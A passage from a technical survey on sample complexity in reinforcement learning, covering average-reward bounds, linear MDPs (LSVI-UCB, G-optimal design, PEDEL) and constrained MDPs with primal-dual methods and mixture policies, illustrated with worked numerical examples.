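up to logarithms. Here $d_{sa}$ is the number of possible next states after action a in state s. On the modified machine at ε = 0.01, this is about 500,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The earlier bound, for an algorithm called Online-DFE, gives about 48 billion, because its main term is $SAD^2/\varepsilon^2$.

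The saving comes from matching data requests to how often the MDP naturally visits each state. Suppose a long run spends only about 1% of its steps in a certain state. Requesting equal numbers of samples from that state and a common one takes about 50 steps per sample. Wang shows that requesting samples in proportion to natural visits takes only one step per sample, with the same worst-case coverage of the policies' long-run behaviour.

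The learner first explores with an artificial reward of 1/(c + 1) for a state-action pair it has visited c times. It then sets a target number of fresh samples for each pair, in proportion to the resulting visit counts, and collects them. It uses these samples to compute a lower bound on the gain of its policy and an upper bound on the best possible gain. If the bounds differ by more than ε, it tries again with longer exploration or more samples.

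Wang's lower bound, like the episodic one, uses a construction with one slightly better action among about SA candidates. Each candidate leaves a rewarding state with probability about 8/D, except the better one, for which this probability is multiplied by 1 − 8ε. Departures are rare, so each sample provides only about ε²/D of information, and the learner needs on the order of $SAD\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ samples even with a generative model.

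A single trajectory is therefore no worse than a simulator in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, if each action has at most two possible next states and ε ≤ 1/32. For general transitions, the same guarantee requires $\varepsilon^2\min\{S,D\} \le 1$. With 10,000 states and a diameter of at least 10,000, this means ε ≤ 0.01. For larger ε, the first term of Wang's bound can dominate, and it is not known whether a better algorithm could avoid it. The results also assume that the learner knows the rewards and can reach every state from every other.

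## Linear MDPs with very many states

Nearly all the bounds so far grow with the number of states. A machine with ten sensors, each reporting a whole number from 1 to 100, has 10²⁰ possible states, and a learner will see only a tiny share of them. To act well in the others, it needs an assumption that lets data from one state inform its choices in another.

The linear MDP makes such an assumption. Every state-action pair has a known vector φ(s,a) of d features, and both the transition probabilities and the expected rewards are linear in these features:

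$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \mu_h(s'), \qquad r_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta_h.$$

The learner does not know the vector $\theta_h$ or the d components of $\mu_h$. A tabular MDP is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature, so d = SA.

For example, suppose a machine has a million states and four actions, and every action either succeeds or fails. The features are the probabilities of success and failure, which the engineer knows for each state and action. The next state comes from one unknown distribution after a success and another after a failure. A table would need four million next-state distributions per step, while the linear model needs two.

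### Why action values are linear

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, show that the action values of every policy in a linear MDP are linear in the features. Substituting the two formulas into the Bellman equation gives

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top w_h^\pi, \qquad w_h^\pi = \theta_h + \sum_{s'} \mu_h(s')\,V_{h+1}^\pi(s').$$

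In the example, suppose a success gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state with an average value of 2, while a failure gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to a state with an average value of 1.2. The weights are 2.5 and 1.3, and an action that succeeds with probability 0.8 has value 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 2.26. The learner estimates two weights at each step instead of four million action values, so d can replace SA in the bounds.

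The components of $\mu_h$ are still distributions over a million states, and with infinitely many states no finite sample could determine them. But the learner only needs the average of the next state's value under each component.

### How strong the assumption is

The features must fully determine the next-state distribution. In the example, two actions with the same success probability must have the same next-state distribution, even if one is taken on a nearly new machine and the other on a worn one. An engineer who doubts this can add features, but the bounds grow with the number of features, d.

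Whether assuming linear value functions is weaker than assuming linear transitions depends on which functions must be linear. Jin and colleagues consider the requirement that, for every policy, one step of the Bellman equation maps every linear function to a linear function. With finitely many states, each with at least two actions whose features differ, this requirement forces the transitions to be linear. *Frozen Policy Iteration*, discussed in an earlier section, makes the weaker assumption that the true action values of each policy are linear.

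Jin and colleagues' guarantee weakens gradually when the MDP is only approximately linear. If the true rewards and transition probabilities are within ζ of a linear model (in total variation distance for transitions), the bound on the shortfall grows by about $\zeta dH^2$, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and H = 10, this is 1,000ζ, so keeping the increase below 1 requires a model accurate to about 0.001.

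Steier warns against applying these bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network. To test the linear model, Steier suggests using regression to fit value functions to data from a random policy, then checking them on held-out data. If the Bellman errors grow with the horizon, the linear model is wrong.

### LSVI-UCB

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), carries the optimism of UCB-VI over to linear MDPs. Before each episode it works backwards from step H. At step h it does the following:

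1. For every past episode, it takes the reward at step h plus the current estimate of the next state's value.
2. It fits these numbers to the features by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. This gives a weight vector $w_h$.
3. It adds a bonus for uncertainty and caps the result at H:

$$\overline Q_h(s,a) = \min\left\{\phi(s,a)^\top w_h + \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\; H\right\}, \qquad \Lambda_h = I + \sum_{\text{past episodes}} \phi\phi^\top.$$

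It then plays the action with the highest $\overline Q_h$ in each state it reaches.

The matrix $\Lambda_h$ measures how much data the learner has in each direction of feature space, and $1/(\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi)$ acts as the number of times it has tried an action with features $\phi$. Suppose the learner has seen the features (1, 0) a hundred times and (0, 1) four times. An action with features (0, 1) then counts as tried five times, and one with features (0.8, 0.2) counts as tried about 70 times, even if the learner has never taken it. Theorists call the bonus elliptical because feature vectors with equal bonuses lie on an ellipse.

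The regret proof follows the tabular one. In a table, the sum of 1/n over all visits at one step is at most about SA log K. Here, the sum of $\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi$ over K episodes is at most about 2d log K, however many states there are. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square roots then sum to at most about $\sqrt{dK}$ per step. Multiplying by H steps and by β, which is of order dH, gives

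$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) \lesssim dH \cdot H\sqrt{dK} = \sqrt{d^3H^4K}.$$

For one fixed value function, β would only need to grow as $\sqrt d$. But the learner computes its value estimates from the same data it uses in the regression, so the confidence bound must hold for every value function it could produce. Each of these functions has about d² free parameters, which come from a weight vector and a d × d matrix. The logarithm of the number of distinguishable functions is therefore of order d², and its square root is the factor d in β. BPI-UCRL had an extra factor of S for a similar reason.

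Drawing a policy at random from the run, as in the conversion from regret, gives an ε-optimal policy with constant probability after about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Jin and colleagues state this bound with H³ in place of H⁴, but their regret bound gives H⁴. The repeat-and-test method raises the success probability to 1 − δ and increases the number of episodes by only a logarithmic factor. The number of test episodes does not depend on d.

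With d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 1, this rate is 10 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The tabular rate for a million states and four actions is 4 billion. Because the linear rate grows as d³, it is smaller than the tabular rate here only when d is below about 74. For a tabular problem with S = 10 and A = 4, d is 40 and the linear rate is 640 million episodes, 16,000 times the tabular rate.

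LSVI-UCB runs in polynomial time, but its running time grows as K² because it refits on all past data before each episode. Jin and colleagues estimate this time as $d^2AK^2H$, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations for 10 million episodes and four actions.

Larger action gaps make the problem easier here too. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) shows that LSVI-UCB's regret grows only logarithmically in the number of steps when the smallest positive action gap g is bounded away from zero. It also proves that any algorithm has regret of at least order Hd/g on some linear MDP. As in tabular problems, a learner that does not know g cannot use such a bound to decide when to stop.

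### Choosing samples by experimental design

With a generative model, the learner can choose which features to sample. G-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, chooses sampling proportions ω that make the least certain prediction as accurate as possible. After t samples with noise variance 1, the prediction for features φ has variance of about $\phi^\top\Lambda(\omega)^{-1}\phi/t$, where $\Lambda(\omega)$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ under ω. The design therefore minimises

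$$\sigma(\omega) = \max_{s,a}\; \phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda(\omega)^{-1}\phi(s,a).$$

Suppose only four feature vectors occur in the machine example. The table gives $\phi^\top\Lambda(\omega)^{-1}\phi$ for each under two designs.

| Features | Equal sampling of all four | Half on (1, 0), half on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.67 | 2 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1.10 | 1.36 |
| (0, 1) | 3.90 | 2 |

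Equal sampling takes three quarters of its samples at vectors that mostly describe success, so it provides little information about failure. To reach the same worst-case accuracy, it needs almost twice as many samples as the second design, which is G-optimal. The second design never samples the two middle vectors, because the outer ones determine their values.

By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, the smallest possible σ is d if the features span all d dimensions, regardless of the number of state-action pairs. If a million states shared these four vectors, the learner could still take all its samples from two state-action pairs.

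Taupin, Jedra and Proutière build an identification algorithm on this design in *Best Policy Identification in Linear MDPs*. They start from the information lower bound of the previous section, whose minimisation over alternative MDPs is again hard to compute. They replace the characteristic time with an upper bound that has an explicit formula. For discount factor γ and smallest action gap g, it is

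$$U(\omega) = \frac{10\,\sigma(\omega)}{3(1-\gamma)^4(g+\varepsilon)^2}.$$

Only σ depends on the sampling proportions, so the G-optimal design minimises this bound for any rewards and transitions. The algorithm GSS (G-Sampling-and-Stop) can therefore compute its proportions before it collects any data. It estimates the rewards and transitions by ridge regression and stops when the number of samples t exceeds its current estimate of U times a threshold of order log(t/δ) + d log(dt). It then outputs the policy that is optimal in the estimated MDP.

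The expected number of samples is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^4(g+\varepsilon)^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta + d\right),$$

up to logarithmic factors. This holds at every δ, unlike the asymptotic guarantees of KLB-TS and PIPS. It also allows ε = 0, since a positive gap keeps the bound finite. With d = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a negligible gap, the bound is about 130 million samples, ignoring constants. The tabular minimax rate for four million state-action pairs is about 400 billion.

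A gap of 0.4 in this example would reduce the 130 million by a factor of 25. But g is the smallest gap over all states, and among a million states, at least one may well have two actions that are almost equally good. The bound then depends on ε alone. GSS also keeps sampling actions that are already clearly bad, because it uses the data only to decide when to stop.

The rate is not optimal in every respect. The paper cites earlier work by Yang and Wang that needs only $d/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples, which is optimal up to logarithms, under the further assumption that there are d "anchor" pairs whose features can be averaged to give those of any other pair. The machine example meets this condition, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) as anchors, but many linear MDPs do not.

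For episodic problems, a variant called GSS-E has a bound of the same form, with $H^4$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)^4$. It still requires a simulator, because in each round it picks one state-action pair and samples it at all $H$ steps. A learner playing real episodes cannot choose its states freely, since they depend on the transitions.

### PEDEL: eliminating policies along trajectories

An online learner can only choose a policy, and the policy determines which features it sees. Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design*, therefore apply experimental design to policies. Write $\phi_{\pi,h}$ for the average feature vector that policy π meets at step h. In a tabular MDP this is the occupancy measure. The policy's value is linear in it:

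$$V_1^\pi(s_1) = \sum_{h=1}^H \phi_{\pi,h}^\top\,\theta_h.$$

Their algorithm, PEDEL (Policy Learning via Experiment Design in Linear MDPs), starts with a finite list Π of policies. In round ℓ its tolerance is $\varepsilon_\ell = 2^{-\ell}$, and the round proceeds as follows:

1. At each step h, it explores until its data determine the rewards and transitions accurately in the direction $\phi_{\pi,h}$ for every policy still on the list.
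2. It uses regression to estimate each policy's average features at step h + 1 from those at step h, and estimates the reward vector $\theta_h$.
3. It multiplies the two estimates, adds up the results over all steps to get each policy's value, and removes every policy whose estimate is more than $2\varepsilon_\ell$ below the highest.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate in every round is within $\varepsilon_\ell$ of the true value. The best policy on the list then always survives, because its estimated value is at most $2\varepsilon_\ell$ below any other policy's. The true value of any survivor is within $4\varepsilon_\ell$ of the best. PEDEL stops when one policy is left or when $4\varepsilon_\ell \le \varepsilon$, and outputs any survivor, so there is no need to draw a policy at random from a low-regret run.

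Step 1 is a design problem in which the learner doesn't know which designs are possible, because they depend on the unknown transitions. PEDEL solves it with artificial rewards, as MOCA does. It finds the policy on the list whose average features $\tilde\phi$ are least certain, and gives every state-action pair the reward $(\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\tilde\phi)^2$, which is large where data would help most. PEDEL collects data by running a low-regret algorithm on this reward, then repeats this for the policy whose average features are now least certain. Wagenmaker and Jamieson prove that this takes at most 20 times as many episodes as the best possible exploration, plus a lower-order term.

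The total number of episodes is at most about

$$H^4\sum_{h=1}^H \inf_{\Lambda}\max_{\pi\in\Pi} \frac{\phi_{\pi,h}^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi_{\pi,h}}{\max\{\Delta(\pi),\,\Delta_{\min},\,\varepsilon\}^2}\left(\log|\Pi| + \log\frac1\delta\right) + C_1.$$

Here Λ ranges over the average feature matrices that exploration policies can produce, Δ(π) is the gap in value between π and the best policy on the list, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the gap between the best and second-best policies. The numerator measures how hard it is to collect data about π, and the denominator measures how precisely the learner needs to know the value of π.

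The numerator can always be kept to at most d, by the same theorem as for G-optimal design. It can be much smaller, because the learner only needs accuracy in directions that affect some policy's value. Suppose all policies in the machine example have average features between (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.2). Exploring with (1, 0) three quarters of the time and (0, 1) otherwise gives a numerator of about 1.01, compared with 1.36 for the G-optimal design. With more dimensions, the reduction can reach a factor of order d.

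The bound is useful only if the list contains a near-optimal policy. Wagenmaker and Jamieson construct a list that contains one for every linear MDP with the given features, and the logarithm of the list's size is of order $dH$ up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, the bound's main term is then $d^2H^6/\varepsilon^2$.

$C_1$ is polynomial in $d$, $H$ and $1/\lambda$, among other quantities, where $\lambda$ measures how well exploration can cover the hardest direction to reach. If only one episode in a million can provide data in some direction, $C_1$ may be very large even though that direction hardly affects any policy's value. Wagenmaker and Jamieson acknowledge this weakness. MOCA handles the same problem in tabular MDPs by dropping states that are too hard to reach.

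### Low regret again slows identification

Optimistic algorithms such as LSVI-UCB can need about d times as many episodes as PEDEL. Wagenmaker and Jamieson prove this with a two-step problem in which the first action decides the probability of reaching a rewarding state. There are three kinds of action:

- The best action reaches the rewarding state with probability 1/2 + 1/(52d).
- Each of d − 1 rivals is worse by a tiny amount Δ. Its features include a component of size $\gamma = 1/(52\sqrt d)$ in a direction of its own.
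- For each of these directions, a probe has features of size 1 along it. A probe reaches the rewarding state with probability 1/2, so it costs 1/(52d) compared with the best action.

To rule out a rival, the learner needs to estimate how much that rival's direction contributes. Playing the rivals themselves takes about 1/Δ² plays of each, or d/Δ² in total. A probe measures the same contribution magnified by a factor of 1/γ, so about γ²/Δ² plays per direction are enough. Since γ² is of order 1/d, probing all d directions takes on the order of 1/Δ² plays in total.

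A learner with low regret cannot make this many probes. For small enough ε, it needs at least on the order of $d\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, however it uses its data afterwards. PEDEL needs about $\log(d/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, plus a term polynomial in d and logarithmic in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The proof of the lower bound applies only to extremely small gaps. It requires d ≥ 2,116, Δ ≤ 1/(10,000d⁴) and ε < Δ/2. At the smallest permitted d, the upper limit on Δ is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. As with MOCA, the theorem establishes that the separation exists but does not show it at values of ε that a user would choose.

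On tabular MDPs, PEDEL's bound can be larger or smaller than the gap-visitation complexity that MOCA achieves. It is smaller when all other policies are far worse than the best one, even if some states off the optimal path have tiny action gaps. It is larger when every action gap is large but some states are rare. Two policies that differ only in a rare state have nearly the same value, so comparing whole policies takes many more episodes than comparing the actions in that state.

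### Exploring without a reward

Reward-free exploration needs an extra factor of $S$ episodes in tabular MDPs, but Wagenmaker, Chen and others proved in 2022 that in linear MDPs, exploring for all rewards at once has the same worst-case dependence on $d$ as exploring for one. According to Wagenmaker and Jamieson, the 2022 algorithm runs in polynomial time and needs about $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The accompanying lower bound of $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ applies even when the learner knows the reward in advance.

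This is consistent with the tabular result. A tabular MDP has d = SA, so d² = S²A², which is more than the S²A that reward-free exploration needs in the tabular case. The hardest linear MDPs of a given dimension are harder than tabular ones, and knowing the reward does not reduce the power of d for them. Knowing the reward can still help on easier problems. In the example with probes, PEDEL's leading term is smaller than the worst-case lower bound by a factor of d².

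The table compares worst-case rates as of mid-2022, ignoring constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. The second row comes from a 2020 algorithm by Zanette and others that has no efficient implementation.

| Method | Episodes | d = 10, H = 10, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB with conversion | $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | 10 million |
| Zanette and others, with conversion | $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 million |
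| Reward-free exploration | $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ | 10 million |
| PEDEL | $d^2H^6/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 million |
| Lower bound | $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000 |

The lower bound settled a question that Jin and colleagues had left open. The usual hard examples for linear bandits, which suggest a factor of d², violate a constraint on linear MDPs, whose feature vectors must all lie on a common hyperplane because transition probabilities sum to 1. These upper and lower bounds now differ only in the power of H. Jin and colleagues expected that variance-based bonuses, like those in UCB-VI, could remove one factor of $\sqrt H$ from LSVI-UCB's regret.

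### The cost of listing policies

PEDEL evaluates every policy on its list, so its running time grows with the size of the list. For d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 1, Wagenmaker and Jamieson's bound on that size is about 10¹⁰¹⁵. No computer could evaluate that many policies, although the number of episodes depends on the size only through its logarithm, which is about 2,300. Wagenmaker and Jamieson leave finding a computationally efficient algorithm with a similar guarantee as an open problem.

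In tabular MDPs, CovGame-based identification and Kone and Jamieson's PIPS avoid listing policies. However, PIPS treats every state, action and step separately, so it does not directly extend to problems where the learner sees most states once or never.

Steier calls instance-dependent identification with function approximation "almost entirely unexplored" and considers gap-based results for linear models a feasible next step. GSS and PEDEL are exceptions, but GSS needs a simulator and PEDEL needs more computation than is feasible. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues made the broader point that sharp and complete results exist only in relatively basic settings.

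## Constrained MDPs when the output is a mixture

Many problems limit how a policy may earn its reward. A wireless sensor, for example, should send as much data as possible without exceeding an average power limit. A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds such limits to the model. Each action has a cost $c_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 as well as a reward, and the learner looks for

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le b.$$

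Here $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the expected total reward and cost of an episode under policy $\pi$, and $b$ is the budget. A policy is feasible if $V_c^\pi \le b$. This limits only the expected cost, so a feasible policy can still exceed the budget in some episodes. From here on, $V^\star$ is the value of the best feasible policy, and a policy's shortfall is $V^\star - V_r^\pi$.

A learner that can only estimate costs may go slightly over budget. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, therefore distinguish two goals:

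- Relaxed feasibility allows a shortfall of up to ε and a cost of up to b + ε.
- Strict feasibility allows a shortfall of up to ε but no cost above b.

The difficulty of the strict goal depends on the Slater constant $\zeta = b - \min_\pi V_c^\pi$, the gap between the budget and the lowest expected cost of any policy. If the budget is 5 and the lowest expected cost is 2, ζ is 3. Results for strict feasibility assume that ζ is positive.

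### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Consider a problem with one state and one step. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.5. The only deterministic policy within the budget plays B and earns no reward. The best feasible policy plays each action with probability 1/2, for an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected cost of 0.5. The optimal policy is therefore stochastic, whereas an unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

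Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that backward induction also fails when there are several states. Whether an action is worth its cost in one state depends on what else the policy could do with the same budget. On the machine from the first section, suppose each repair costs 1 and the budget is 0.6 per episode. A deterministic policy that repairs a worn machine at any step spends at least 1, so the best feasible deterministic policy is always-run, with value 1.2. The best feasible policy overall repairs at step 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise runs the machine, for a value of 1.536. It never repairs at step 2, although the unconstrained optimum does, because a repair there adds only 0.08 to the expected return, compared with 0.56 at step 1.

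If the transition probabilities are known, a linear program finds such a policy. Its variables are the occupancy probabilities $d_h(s,a)$:

$$\max_{d \ge 0} \sum_{h,s,a} d_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h,s,a} d_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a) \le b,$$

$$\sum_a d_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P_{h-1}(s \mid s',a')\,d_{h-1}(s',a') \quad \text{for } h \ge 2, \qquad \sum_a d_1(s_1,a) = 1.$$

All other states have probability zero at step 1. The equalities ensure that the probability of being in each state equals the probability of moving there from the previous step. Dividing $d_h(s,a)$ by its sum over actions gives a single stochastic policy, as in the conversion of a mixture. With one budget, some optimal solution randomises in at most one state at one step, and the machine's policy does so only at the start.

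### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian replaces the budget with a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^\pi - \lambda\,(V_c^\pi - b).$$

For a fixed multiplier λ, maximising L over policies means solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, so backward induction works again. The minimum of $\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ over λ ≥ 0 equals $V^\star$. Any λ* that attains this minimum is at most H/ζ, because evaluating L at the policy with the smallest expected total c gives $V^\star \ge \lambda^\star\zeta$, and $V^\star$ is at most H.

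A primal-dual method searches for this price. In round t it finds the best policy $\pi_t$ for the current price, then changes the price according to how far that policy is over or under budget:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_t + \eta\,(V_c^{\pi_t} - b)\}.$$

In the two-action problem, A is the best response when the price is below 1 and B when it is above 1. At exactly 1 they tie, so the learner can't determine from the correct price alone that it should play them equally often. Suppose the price starts at 0, η is 0.1 and the learner breaks ties in favour of A. It plays A for 20 rounds, while the price rises to 1. It then plays A once more, which raises the price to 1.05. Next it plays B, which lowers the price back to 1, and from then on it alternates between A and B.

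After 1,000 rounds, the average reward and average cost are both 0.51. The average excess over the budget keeps shrinking because each unit of total excess raises the Lagrange multiplier by η = 0.1. The final multiplier is 1, so the total excess is at most 1/0.1 = 10, or 0.01 per round. The mixture of all the policies played is therefore almost feasible and almost optimal.

### How errors cancel

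Every policy in that mixture is bad on its own:

| | Reward shortfall | Cost above budget |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Even mixture | 0 | 0 |

Efroni and colleagues call this effect cancellation of errors. They compare two measures of a run. The signed sum adds the numbers in each column, while the stronger sum first replaces negative numbers with zero. Over 1,000 episodes split evenly between A and B, both signed sums are zero and both stronger sums are 250.

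Which sum an algorithm controls depends on how it plans. Efroni and colleagues bound the stronger sums for two algorithms that solve an optimistic linear program before each episode, but only the signed sums for their two Lagrangian algorithms. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain that the basic primal-dual method oscillates and only its average converges, so the limitation is not a weakness of the proofs.

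With more than one constraint, a mixture can be feasible even if none of its members is. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation* (Sengupta, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safe region with danger on both sides. A mixture of one policy that strays left and one that strays right can look safe on average, although each policy is always in danger.

### Where the conversion from regret fails

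Drawing a few policies from a low-regret run and testing them no longer works in a CMDP. A randomly drawn policy's expected shortfall and expected excess cost still equal the averages over the run, but Markov's inequality does not apply because either quantity can be negative for an individual policy. In the two-action problem, both averages are close to zero, yet for any ε below 0.5 every policy in the run fails one of the two requirements.

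Testing doesn't help, because it can only select a good candidate if there is one. The repeat-and-test method needs each candidate to be good with probability at least 1/2, and here that probability is zero. More test episodes only make it clearer that A exceeds the cost limit and that B's reward is too low. The argument for picking the smallest certificate also fails. Some policy in the run has a shortfall no larger than the average, and some policy has an excess cost no larger than the average, but they may not be the same policy.

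Since $L(\pi,\lambda^\star) \le V^\star$ for every policy $\pi$, the policy's shortfall plus $\lambda^\star$ times its excess cost is never negative. Markov's inequality therefore applies to this sum, so most policies in a good run have a small one. But a small sum doesn't make a policy good. In the two-action problem, $\lambda^\star$ is 1 and the sum is exactly zero for both A and B.

The conversion does work for algorithms that bound the stronger sums, which count only the positive parts of the shortfall and the excess cost. If each positive part averages at most ε/4, at most a quarter of the policies have a shortfall above ε and at most a quarter exceed the budget by more than ε. At least half the policies are therefore within ε on both, so a few drawn at random will very likely include a good one. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) estimates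 that the regret bounds of Efroni and colleagues translate into about $S^2AH^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

Sengupta and colleagues change the Lagrangian so that staying under budget adds nothing to it. With a Lagrange multiplier of 2, the best response in the two-action problem is then to play each action with probability 1/2. They show that some single iterate has a Lagrangian value close to the optimum. However, the learner's objective is no longer a sum of rewards, so each round requires more than solving an ordinary MDP.

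They also ran the ordinary primal-dual method in a warehouse simulator with four constraints, where it consistently found feasible single policies across 20 random seeds. One of these policies emptied 20.5 containers per hour, compared with 9.2 for random actions and 61.8 for an unconstrained policy that broke two of the constraints. Without the best feasible value for comparison, the experiment doesn't show whether the warehouse policy was close to optimal. Feasibility alone doesn't establish this, since always playing B in the two-action problem is also feasible.

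### Learning a near-optimal mixture online

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, obtain the best known rates for a learner that plays real episodes under one constraint. Their algorithm adds a variance-based bonus to rewards and subtracts a similar one from costs, so it is optimistic about both. Each episode proceeds as follows:

1. Starting from a price of zero, the learner runs T rounds of the primal-dual method on its estimated CMDP, with an adjusted budget b′. It rounds each price to a grid.
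2. It draws one of the T resulting policies at random and plays it for the episode.
3. If the number of visits to some state-action pair at some step has doubled, it re-estimates the transition probabilities there, using only the data since the last update.

After K episodes, the algorithm returns the uniform mixture of the K episode policies, each of which is itself a mixture of T policies.

The Lagrange multiplier and the infrequent updates are both there to make the proof work. A policy that meets the budget exactly in the estimated CMDP depends on the estimates at all steps at once, so its estimation error is hard to bound. With a fixed multiplier, the learner can plan backwards, so the values at later steps do not depend on the estimates at earlier ones. The grid keeps the number of possible multipliers finite. These changes let Liu, Li and Yang use the technique that Zhang and colleagues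 developed for unconstrained problems.

For relaxed feasibility, the learner sets b′ = b + ε/2. The best feasible policy then has at least ε/2 to spare, so the optimal price is at most about H/ε, however small ζ is. The regret and the total excess cost each include an estimation error of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. The other errors come from the adjusted budget, the rounding and the finite number of rounds, and suitable settings make them small enough. The mixture is therefore ε-optimal and at most ε over budget, with high probability, after

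$$K \approx \frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. This matches Domingues and colleagues' lower bound for unconstrained problems, which also applies here because a CMDP may have a budget that never matters.

Both measures behind this result are signed, so positive and negative terms can cancel. The total excess cost sums $V_c^{\pi^k} - b$ over all episodes, then replaces a negative total with zero. Liu, Li and Yang motivate their work with accidents during training, but a learner that alternated between A and B would have a total excess of zero while exceeding the budget in every second episode.

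### Why zero violation takes more data

For strict feasibility, the learner tightens the budget by a margin Δ that covers its estimation errors. Tightening loses some reward. Mixing the best feasible policy with the cheapest one, which gets weight Δ/ζ, saves at least Δ in cost and loses at most HΔ/ζ in reward. To keep this loss below ε/2, Liu, Li and Yang set

$$\Delta = \frac{\zeta\varepsilon}{2H}.$$

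The learner must therefore estimate costs to within about ζε/H instead of ε. This multiplies the relaxed rate by H²/ζ², giving $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes.

The table shows both rates for S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Goal | Episodes | Primal-dual rounds per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Strict, ζ = 5 | 160,000 | 1,600 |
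| Strict, ζ = 1 | 4 million | 1 million |
| Strict, ζ = 0.5 | 16 million | 16 million |

Vaswani and colleagues show that the extra data is unavoidable, because a small error in estimating cost can rule out the best policy. Suppose the budget is 0.5, a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0.4, and a better action has reward 1 and cost 0.5. Always playing the better action is optimal, and ζ is 0.1. If a learner can only establish that the better action's cost is at most 0.501, it must play the safe action about 1% of the time to be sure of meeting the budget. An uncertainty of 0.001 in the cost therefore reduces the reward by 0.01, which is 1/ζ times as much. The loss also grows in proportion to the horizon.

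For discounted problems with a simulator, they turn this into a lower bound of $SA\log(1/\delta)/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ transitions. Liu, Li and Yang translate it into $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes and conclude that their strict rate is optimal too. They argue that learning online cannot be easier than learning with a simulator, because a simulator can imitate an online learner. But an episode contains $H$ transitions, so this argument alone gives only $H^4$. The fifth factor of $H$ has to come from transition probabilities that change from step to step, as it does in unconstrained problems.

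Whether the output is a mixture affects the guarantee but not the lower bound. For a mixture, "zero violation" means that its average cost is at most b. In the two-action problem, a mixture with slightly more B than A satisfies this, but a user who draws one policy and keeps it has almost an even chance of drawing A and exceeding the budget by 0.5 in every episode. Tightening the budget only reduces how often A appears in the mixture.

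The mixture can also be very large. In the relaxed example, the transition estimates change at most about 6,000 times and each set of estimates produces 10,000 policies, so the mixture can contain up to about 60 million policies. The user must store them or recompute each one from saved estimates and Lagrange multipliers.

### Learning with a simulator

Even with a simulator, the methods that match these rates return mixtures. Vaswani and colleagues draw the same number of samples for every state-action pair, estimate the transition probabilities once, and run every round of the primal-dual method on those estimates. They add a little random noise to the rewards so that each value of the Lagrange multiplier has a clear best policy in the estimated MDP. This lets them bound the estimation error of policies that depend on the data, without the factor of S that a bound for all policies would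 add.

Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, extend the approach to linear MDPs whose costs are also linear in the d features. Their framework works with any methods for solving an unconstrained MDP and evaluating a policy. If both methods have errors of at most f, the mixture has a shortfall of at most 4f and exceeds the budget by at most 6f. For strict feasibility, the shortfall can be as large as 16f/(ζ(1 − γ)). They choose the samples using a near-optimal experimental design, so the data come from only about d state-action pairs.

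Wei, Li and Yang (2025) study long-run average reward and cost in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*. In their rates, B bounds the bias span of every deterministic policy, for both reward and cost, and L bounds the expected time before a policy settles into the states it keeps revisiting. The table gives the number of transitions for each setting, up to logarithmic factors.

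| Setting | Relaxed | Strict | Lower bound for strict |
|---|---|---|---|
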